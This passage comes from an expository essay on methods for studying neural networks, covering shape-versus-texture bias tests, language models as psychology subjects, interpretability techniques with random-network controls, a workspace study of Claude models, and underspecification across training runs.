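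The kind of image matters too. When trained on medical images, ResNet-50 generally depended more on colour, and when trained on satellite and aerial images, it depended more on texture. Claims about what CNNs rely on should therefore probably specify what the CNNs were trained to classify.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise what was in the conflict images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then built a set of 6,000 new images that present each cue in a purer form, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Agreement on the new images rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

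Kim and colleagues also changed how shape bias is calculated. The usual score divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%, and a network's "shape bias" can rise simply because it has become worse at textures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, still uses this ratio. Kim and colleagues instead score each cue separately. An image scores 1 if the correct category is the network's top choice, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the average across images is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Texture preference is then texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

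For the standard ResNet-50, texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. A well-known bias disappeared when the researchers changed the pictures and the score but not the network. However, the 0.49 partly reflects which categories Kim and colleagues chose, because it compares how well a network recognises clocks by their shape with how well it recognises strawberries by their texture. They also validated their test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after training meant to encourage one. That check is reasonable, but it means the test can't serve as independent evidence for those expectations.

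### What counts as shape?

Part of the disagreement arises because "shape" can mean the shape of a part, such as a wheel, or the arrangement of wheels, doors and windows that makes a car. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested for arrangement alone. They used an image generator to produce 16 square tiles that form one animal, say a wolf, in one order and another, say an elephant, in a different order. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so knowing which tiles are present is not enough to tell them apart. A network gets credit only if it identifies both pictures. With nine categories, a network that guessed at random would do so less than 2% of the time.

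Scores among the 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level. Two networks with ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75% scored 23.6% and 77.8% on the anagrams. The higher-scoring one had learned from images paired with text, and the lower-scoring one from category labels. Training on repainted images made little or no difference to anagram scores, though it had greatly raised shape bias on the conflict test. Presumably the networks trained this way had learned to ignore texture without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together.

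This fits the older results better than the opposing titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the image in large blocks, and Geirhos and colleagues started from evidence that CNNs could do without the overall layout. Standard CNNs trained on ImageNet seem to need local detail much more than overall layout. The size of the patch largely determines whether that detail is called "texture" or "local shape".

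### Newer vision models

More recent systems often combine an image network with a language model, so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such vision-language models the original conflict images and asked which of 16 categories best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, far above ResNet-50's 22% but well below the human 96%. Language seems to increase shape bias even when it plays a smaller part. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a small set of conflict images, standard image networks still mostly follow texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift towards shape.

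Tests with silhouettes now give a different result too. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared them with the human responses that Geirhos and colleagues had published. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, who had seen each image for only 300 milliseconds. For the image networks that cannot answer in words, Athreya and Malladi first used other silhouettes to work out how each network represented each category, an advantage the CNNs of 2018 did not have.

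Athreya and Malladi also asked whether the models made mistakes on the same images as people. Accurate observers often agree because both are usually right, so the measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Only four of the 34 models, all proprietary, matched people as well as people match one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. CLIP was about as accurate as people and made similar mistakes, while SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, was more accurate and shared few of the human errors.

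A model that resembled people on one task did not necessarily resemble them on another. The battery also included picking the odd colour or object out of three and counting the colours in a chart. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated weakly to moderately (0.15 to 0.62), so there may be no general fact about how closely a model's vision resembles human vision.

### Language models as subjects

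Language models look easier to test, because many psychology experiments are already in words. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a set of classic tasks. One was the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active young woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 handled written problems of this kind about as well as people or better, and it beat people at a game of repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. But small changes to the written problems could cause serious errors, and it failed a test of causal reasoning.

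The Linda problem is famous, and textbooks and websites repeat it along with the usual answers. Language models train on text from the web, so a model may reproduce the textbook answer, or even the textbook mistake, from its training data. Binz and Schulz's altered versions are one remedy, since a memorised answer will often be wrong after the change. Writing new items is safer. Ritter's team had already done something similar for images by looking for objects unlikely to be in ImageNet. The silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi used have been public for years, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

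A model's answer to a moral question can depend as much on the wording as on the content. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a follow-up, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no". The same model could therefore give opposite advice depending on whether it was asked if someone should act or if they should refrain. If the researchers had used only one phrasing, they might have mistaken what was partly a tendency to answer "no" for a moral view.

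The vision results have the same weakness. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing the instructions, for example by asking it to identify the main shape, with little effect on its accuracy. Their neutral question is a sensible default, but a single figure omits this 23-point range. The usual remedy is to vary the wording, include negated versions and report the spread.

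Whether a multimodal model relies more on language or on images can depend on what they are about. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests six models with a method from research on human perception, in which the experimenter provides two slightly different cues to the same quantity and measures how much each affects the answer. If the image indicates 0.50 and the text 0.60, an answer of 0.53 gives the image a weight of 0.7. An ideal observer would weight each cue by its reliability. The models gave a ruler in the image an average weight between 0.01 and 0.49, where the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, and the two models that read the ruler worst fell furthest short. When the image instead showed a colour that conflicted with the one language would suggest, the models reported the colour in the image 64% to 79% of the time.

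### Right or wrong for another reason

A model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. James Strachan and colleagues reported both in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), which compared language models with 1,907 people. One task described a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact, and asked whether the speaker knew it. GPT-4 did badly, while LLaMA2, a generally weaker model, did better than people. Follow-up questions varied how likely the speaker was to know the fact. The results suggested that LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said, which was the right answer in the original task. GPT-4 could identify the more likely possibility but tended not to commit to an answer.

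*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested the spatial judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash by asking them to judge statements about rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. In one scene, the question was whether a cube could pass between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube spanned 132 pixels in the image and the gap only 60, because the cube was nearer the camera. Measured on the ground, the cube was 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it would have fit. All three models said it would not.

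In randomly arranged scenes, a shortcut such as comparing widths in the picture would usually give the right answer. For four of the five relations that Dan tested, the corresponding shortcut agreed with the truth on 82% to 99% of statements, so a model could score well without working out the layout. Dan balanced the items so that each shortcut was right exactly half the time, and compared accuracy on the two halves. Overall accuracy was 76% to 86%, but the models did 18 to 37 percentage points better where the shortcut was right than where it was wrong.

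The errors could still mean that the models don't understand the relations, that they read the words differently, or that they find the awkward scenes harder for some unrelated reason. When Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, so they could reason about the relations once they had the layout. The results for two relations were confounded by other factors. The models read "between" more loosely than it was used in the benchmark, and for "touching", every item on which the shortcut failed showed one object partly hiding another. Excluding these two relations reduced the gap to between 7 and 29 points. The models also ran at a low reasoning-effort setting, and raising it narrowed but did not close the gap on the fitting questions for two of them.

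In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics of deep learning tend to measure networks against an inflated picture of human performance, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. Before concluding from a network's errors that it lacks an ability, researchers should check how people do under the same conditions, including the same instructions and limits on time and information. In Dan's results, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected for distance about as much as people do, and people looking at real scenes also fail to correct for it fully. It would be odd to treat this error as ordinary perception in a person but as a sign of shallow processing in the model.

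### Severe tests

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, accepting too quickly that networks resemble people. Their paper *On the Importance of Severely Testing Deep Learning Models of Cognition* (2023) applies an idea associated with the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Severe testing matters especially for networks because they have many adjustable weights and can solve the same task in many ways. Bowers and colleagues give several examples of researchers who claimed a resemblance without testing it severely, and they partly blame reviewers who prefer positive results.

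By this standard, the same experiment can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. Ritter's triples were a fair test of whether Inception groups objects by shape rather than colour, since a network that grouped by colour would have scored well below 0.5. But they were a poor test of whether Inception has children's shape bias, because a network could easily pass without the human preference for shape over texture. GoogLeNet's later results suggest that this is roughly what happened.

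In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models, including on some tasks it had not been trained on. They described it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Bowers and colleagues replied by testing Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. It could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

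The reply is a good example of a severe test. If Centaur remembered things the way people do, it should have had trouble with long lists of digits, and it did not. This result counts against the claim that Centaur uses a human process to make the kinds of choices it trained on. It does not undermine the model's predictions of those choices, which could be useful whatever produces them.

### What behaviour reveals about mechanism

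A behavioural test that covers every possible input establishes the function a network has learned, but not the steps it uses to compute that function. The two networks described earlier, for example, agree on all four possible inputs but compute OR by different steps. An image network has far too many possible inputs to test, so the experimenter has to generalise from a sample, and the ResNet-50 case shows how much the conclusion depends on that sample.

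Behaviour supports some conclusions about mechanism, mostly negative ones. Any procedure that uses the tiles in a visual anagram but ignores their positions must give the same answer for the wolf and the elephant. A network that identifies both pictures in 78% of pairs cannot be using such a procedure. Doshi and colleagues checked this reasoning on networks that process only small patches and cannot combine them by position, and those networks performed near chance. The test therefore shows that the better networks use the arrangement of the parts, but not how they represent it.

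A further behavioural test can sometimes separate models that make similar mistakes. Dan asked the models to draw a map of each scene as seen from above, and scored the maps on a scale where 0 means a copy of the layout in the picture and 1 means the true layout on the ground. GPT-5.5's maps scored −0.01 and 0.12 at two levels of difficulty, and Claude Opus 5.5's scored 0.60 and 0.63. Both models made more errors where the picture was misleading, but GPT-5.5 seems to have hardly corrected for distance, while Opus 5.5 corrected for more than half of its effect. However, the map is also an output, and a model might not use anything like it when answering a question.

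Psychologists can also use response times, since a task that takes longer has probably involved more steps. Response times don't provide this information for a network that processes each image in a single pass, because it does the same amount of arithmetic every time. Researchers can compensate by examining the network's internal workings. Ritter and colleagues said they had not expected their experiment to explain how weights and images interact to produce a shape bias, and they suggested removing neurons to find out.

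## What do experiments inside a network add?

Experiments on a network's internals can reveal steps in its computation that behavioural tests can't identify. Researchers mostly use probing, ablation and activation patching. All three are easy to follow in the two-step OR network from the first section. Its output is input 1 plus input 2 minus h, where the neuron h fires only when both inputs are 1.

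### Reading, removing and copying

A researcher probes a network by recording its activations on many inputs and training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those activations. A probe on h would learn to predict perfectly whether both inputs are 1. This shows that the activations carry the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. A probe would do equally well on an added neuron that always matched h but had an outgoing weight of 0, even though that neuron would have no effect on the network's output.

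Ablation means removing a component, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value. With h fixed at zero, the outputs change from 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 2, so the network needs h only when both inputs are 1. A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a network had two copies of h and subtracted 1 whenever at least one of them fired. Removing either copy alone would make no difference, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither did anything. Large networks also contain redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, cites work on language models in which other pathways make up for an ablated one.

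Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. In this network, h is 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and 0 when they are 1 and 0. Copying the value of h from the first run into the second changes the second run's output from 1 to 0, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This shows both that h affects the output and how. The one-neuron OR network has no internal neuron like h, so patching can distinguish the two networks even though they behave identically.

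Patching and ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the example, h never fires on the inputs 1 and 0 unless a researcher forces it to. This is harmless in such a small network, but in a large one an artificial state may activate a pathway the network does not normally use, and the researcher may mistake that pathway for the usual one.

### Experiments on a chip

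Such techniques are hard to evaluate on systems that nobody understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

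Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Many transistors made no difference, many were necessary for all three games, and some were necessary for only one. Even these last transistors are not specific to a game. They make up logic gates, which make up parts such as adders, which the games use in different ways. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that one region was dedicated to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they were only very indirectly connected to it.

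The methods found real structure, including signals from the chip's clock, but missed the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers that engineers use to explain how the chip works. The ablation results were correct, since Donkey Kong would not start without certain transistors. But the fact that a game needs a transistor does not show that the transistor is responsible for the game. Starting a video game is also a very coarse behaviour. Ablation might have led Jonas and Kording to the adder if they had tested whether the chip could still add two numbers, but they would have needed to suspect that the chip had an adder.

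### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that people who study networks often make similar leaps. They were especially wary of pictures, which can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not they do. One common technique generates the image that activates a neuron most strongly. For a neuron that responds to random static, it may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. In another case, researchers found that the activity of one neuron in a text-predicting network tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When others later removed this "sentiment neuron", the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

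Leavitt and Morcos recommend turning an intuition into a hypothesis that a specific result would refute. Their example starts with the claim that feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing, are "the foundation" of a network's function, which can't be refuted because "foundation" is too vague. It is better to predict that such neurons exist, but they might exist by chance or do nothing useful. It is better still to predict that removing them will lower the network's accuracy.

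The strongest version of these experiments concerns neurons that respond to curves. If the network relies on these neurons individually, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern across many neurons, removing that pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron. The results can then support one account over the other, and the size of the effect matters as well as its direction.

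Ablation cannot test every such claim, because it shows only what a finished network depends on. Another network might have learned the same task without that kind of neuron. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised neurons for responding much more to some categories than to others. The resulting networks mostly did not need this selectivity, and some performed better without it.

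### Untrained networks as controls

A method for explaining what a network has learned should give a different explanation when the network has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced all the network's weights with random ones, and, as Leavitt and Morcos recount, many methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps often resembled the output of a program that only finds edges, and they looked sensible because people also find edges informative.

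*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

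The paper's equivalent is BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe on its activations could still classify film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance. This is possible because random layers scramble the words of a review without destroying all the information in them. "Awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, so the probe can learn which one indicates a positive review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

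A probe's accuracy should therefore exceed what the same kind of probe achieves on random networks, and not just chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test with 100 random versions of a network. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

so the smallest possible value is about 0.01, when none of them does.

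On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. When the probes had to label parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions. In a third experiment, probes on the small language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to words before any other processing, explained about 45% of the variation. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones.

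These results show that this kind of probe, on this many reviews, can't establish that BERT gained information about sentiment from training, but they don't rule it out. In the geography test, the random versions kept the model's trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers added, and the 45% may reflect a good deal of learning.

Researchers have applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained autoencoders on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with random weights. In a common automated test, one language model describes what seems to activate a dictionary entry, and a model uses that description to predict when the entry will be active. Entries from random and trained transformers got similar scores,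 so a high score appears to be poor evidence that an entry corresponds to something the network learned. The two dictionaries could still differ greatly in content, since "active on the word *the*" may score as well as a description of something abstract.

Claims about circuits need different tests. Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed checking whether a circuit that supposedly carries out a task preserves the network's behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains any unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from earlier research. Those deliberately built into a network did well, while those that researchers had discovered in trained language models met the criteria to varying degrees.

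### Looking for a workspace

According to global workspace theory in psychology, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read, so that we can talk about it and reason with it. In the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) drew on this theory to look for representations with similar functions in Claude models. They took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

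They started with what a model is disposed to say. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it keeps a list of activations that successive layers update. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to this list at one layer affected the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

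J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

They then multiplied J by the table of weights that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible token. Each row of the product is a direction in activation space that, on average, makes the model more likely to say a particular token, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J. Their "J-space" consists of activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

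Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, Claude answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

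Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the direction for "spider" simply contains a little of the direction for "8" by also swapping the answers directly. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swaps, which is hard to explain if they worked only by swapping the answers.

A further experiment tested whether the J-space was special or just one of many places to intervene. The team represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split this average into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed, so most of the remainder's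 effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

The results also show why reading information out of a network is not enough to tell whether the network uses it. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages in various languages, the name of the language was about equally visible in the activations whatever the task. A researcher who had only looked at the activations might have concluded that Claude used this representation for every task.

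The team's most drastic intervention removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token. In its strongest form, this reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude reported the concept 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that seemed to specialise in relaying J-space content, but it did not fall when they disabled random heads in the same layers.

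Much of this is what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, but one central claim is harder to refute than it should be. Gurnee and colleagues say that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing does not. They also suggest defining automatic processing in a language model as processing that does not need the J-space, and under that definition the claim could never fail. The claim was a real prediction for the Spanish passages, where continuing a text is fairly easy to distinguish from naming its language. The distinction is less clear for other tasks. They list one-step factual recall as automatic, but removing the J-space directions badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, though some of its questions may take more than one step. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

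### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic invited several experts to respond and published their comments as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They had a stake in the result, but they also pointed out important differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through feedback loops, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The J-space also seemed too large, since it had about 25 active directions and people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory.

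In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first version of the study did not show anything similar in Claude. Anthropic then tested for this by blending the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. Anthropic also gave Claude lists of unrelated words and found that only about six were present in the J-space at a time. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

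Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a more basic problem. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and "broadcast" means that all of them receive its contents. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that Claude contains such modules. Butlin and colleagues argue that without them it is less clear what would count as broadcast, even if the J-space influences many parts of the network.

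This objection weakens the comparison with the brain, but most of the experimental results still hold. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer whether or not Claude has a workspace. The theory was still useful, because it led the researchers to look for representations that many processes could use and to compare tasks they might not otherwise have compared. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights anyone can download.

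### Several levels, and a presupposition

The researchers needed three techniques to answer their questions about the Spanish passages. They asked Claude questions to learn what it could do, read its activations to learn what information they contained, and changed the activations to learn what information it used. Many researchers, including Davies and Khakzar with their version of Marr's levels, conclude more generally that networks need to be analyzed at several levels with different tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that predicting what a network will do requires a different kind of description from controlling it.

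The argument is persuasive, but it leaves open what the units are at each level. Engineers can describe the 6502 in terms of adders because its designers built them in. In a trained network, researchers have to choose between neurons, dictionary entries, word directions and other units. They also need to know how a finding at one level constrains the others. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of interventions, is meant to make that relation precise.

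The choice of units matters most when an experiment fails. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap would work for many questions, for example whether replacing "France" with "China" would make Claude give China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the direction that makes it say "four" may not be the one it uses to represent the number 4. The first explanation concerns how Claude calculates, while the second means only that the researchers changed the wrong direction. They could not tell which was right without knowing how Claude represents 4.

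A successful intervention depends less on such knowledge. Changing the "spider" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, whatever we call that direction. But the claim that Claude was representing a spider also assumes that a direction represents whatever it makes the model more likely to say. Similarly, patching shows that the neuron h reduces the output by 1 when it fires, but not whether h computes AND or OR.

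Experiments inside a network therefore presuppose some account of what a representation is, but they can also show that the account needs correcting. Gurnee and colleagues found that their word directions influenced the next layer up to about ten times as strongly as a random direction did. In some layers, however, certain sparse-autoencoder directions had an even stronger influence. The team took this as evidence that the word directions only approximate the ones Claude uses, partly because many concepts don't have a single-token name.

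## How far does training data settle what a network computes?

A network gets its weights from training, so one might hope to work out what it computes by studying the training data instead of the network. How well this could work depends on which of three claims is true:

- The data settle the network's outputs on inputs like those it trained on.
- The data settle its outputs on other kinds of input.
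- The data settle the steps by which it computes those outputs.

Training data come fairly close to settling a network's outputs on familiar inputs, but they often leave its outputs on unfamiliar ones open. There is even less reason to think that they settle the steps the network takes to compute its outputs.

### Structure or noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. Nothing in a photograph predicted its new label, so a network could get the labels right only by memorising them.

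A small version of Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on randomly labelled training photographs, although the team had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. The same network with the same settings scored 85.75% on new photographs when trained on the correct labels. Only the labels differed, so they must account for the gap. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every training label, but its accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

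The experiment also shows that the architecture rules out little. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, far fewer than their Inception network had.

This poses a problem for a standard explanation of why learning works, that a learner too simple to fit noise must have found a real pattern if it fits the data. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, the networks in these experiments can fit noise and yet generalise well. They also do not depend on the usual measures against memorisation. Inception lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on new photographs when it was trained without weight decay, which keeps weights small, and without randomly cropped copies of the photographs.

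Many functions fit all the correct training labels. Some of them would do badly on new photographs, but training usually finds one that does well. The labels can't explain this preference, since all of these functions fit them equally well. It must come from the network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. So even on familiar kinds of input, the data determine the outputs only in combination with that bias.

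Photographs keep their visual structure even when their labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports on networks trained first on randomly labeled images and then on different images. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second and sometimes hurt, so the networks had learned something about images in general as well as the labels.

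### Alike on one test, different on another

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples of the kind they trained on. A standard test uses such examples, so it can't distinguish these models. Which one engineers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

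D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β is 0.5 and D is 5 and when β is 0.4 and D is 10, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the same early data but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart.

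They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and changed only the seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

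The copies' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a copy's score on standard images did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones. More data did not eliminate this variation. Copies of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast and by 0.1 points on standard images.

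D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the data favour the wrong answer. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Every copy of a good learner should make that mistake, because the ink helps predict the labels. When copies fail in different ways, the data probably contain too little information to choose between them.

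Copies of a network with the same overall accuracy can still disagree about individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of standard ImageNet images on average, and for 51% of ObjectNet images. Even for familiar inputs, the training data determine a network's overall accuracy more tightly than its answer to any particular input.

Some variation between runs depends on which examples happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated how much would remain with unlimited test examples. Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs each, the test error of the smaller version of BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 points and that of the larger version 2.24 points. The estimates for an unlimited test were 0.21 and 2.08, so most of the variation in the smaller model came from the choice of test examples. The shape bias of the Inception copies was measured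 on 50 triples, so some of its variation may have the same source. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether the copies' scores varied more than they would if errors fell on the copies at random. The scores did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), but not detectably on standard ImageNet (p = 0.203).

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on standard examples, and pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of these examples.

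McCoy, Min and Linzen also tested the models on sentences where a shortcut fails. In ordinary training data, a sentence often follows from another if they share all their words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Guessing would have scored 50%, so some of the models had evidently adopted the shortcut. On five of the test's six broad categories, however, the runs were reasonably consistent. Fine-tuning data and BERT's earlier training seem to settle much of a model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences, but runs can still differ widely on particular kinds of sentence.

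These gaps can matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated a profession with women and the share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Predicting errors from the training task

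Even if data leave many outputs open, they may make some errors more likely than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) try to predict a language model's errors from its training task, which is mainly predicting the next word of internet text. They compare this with biology, where Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on spatial memory tests than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden food.

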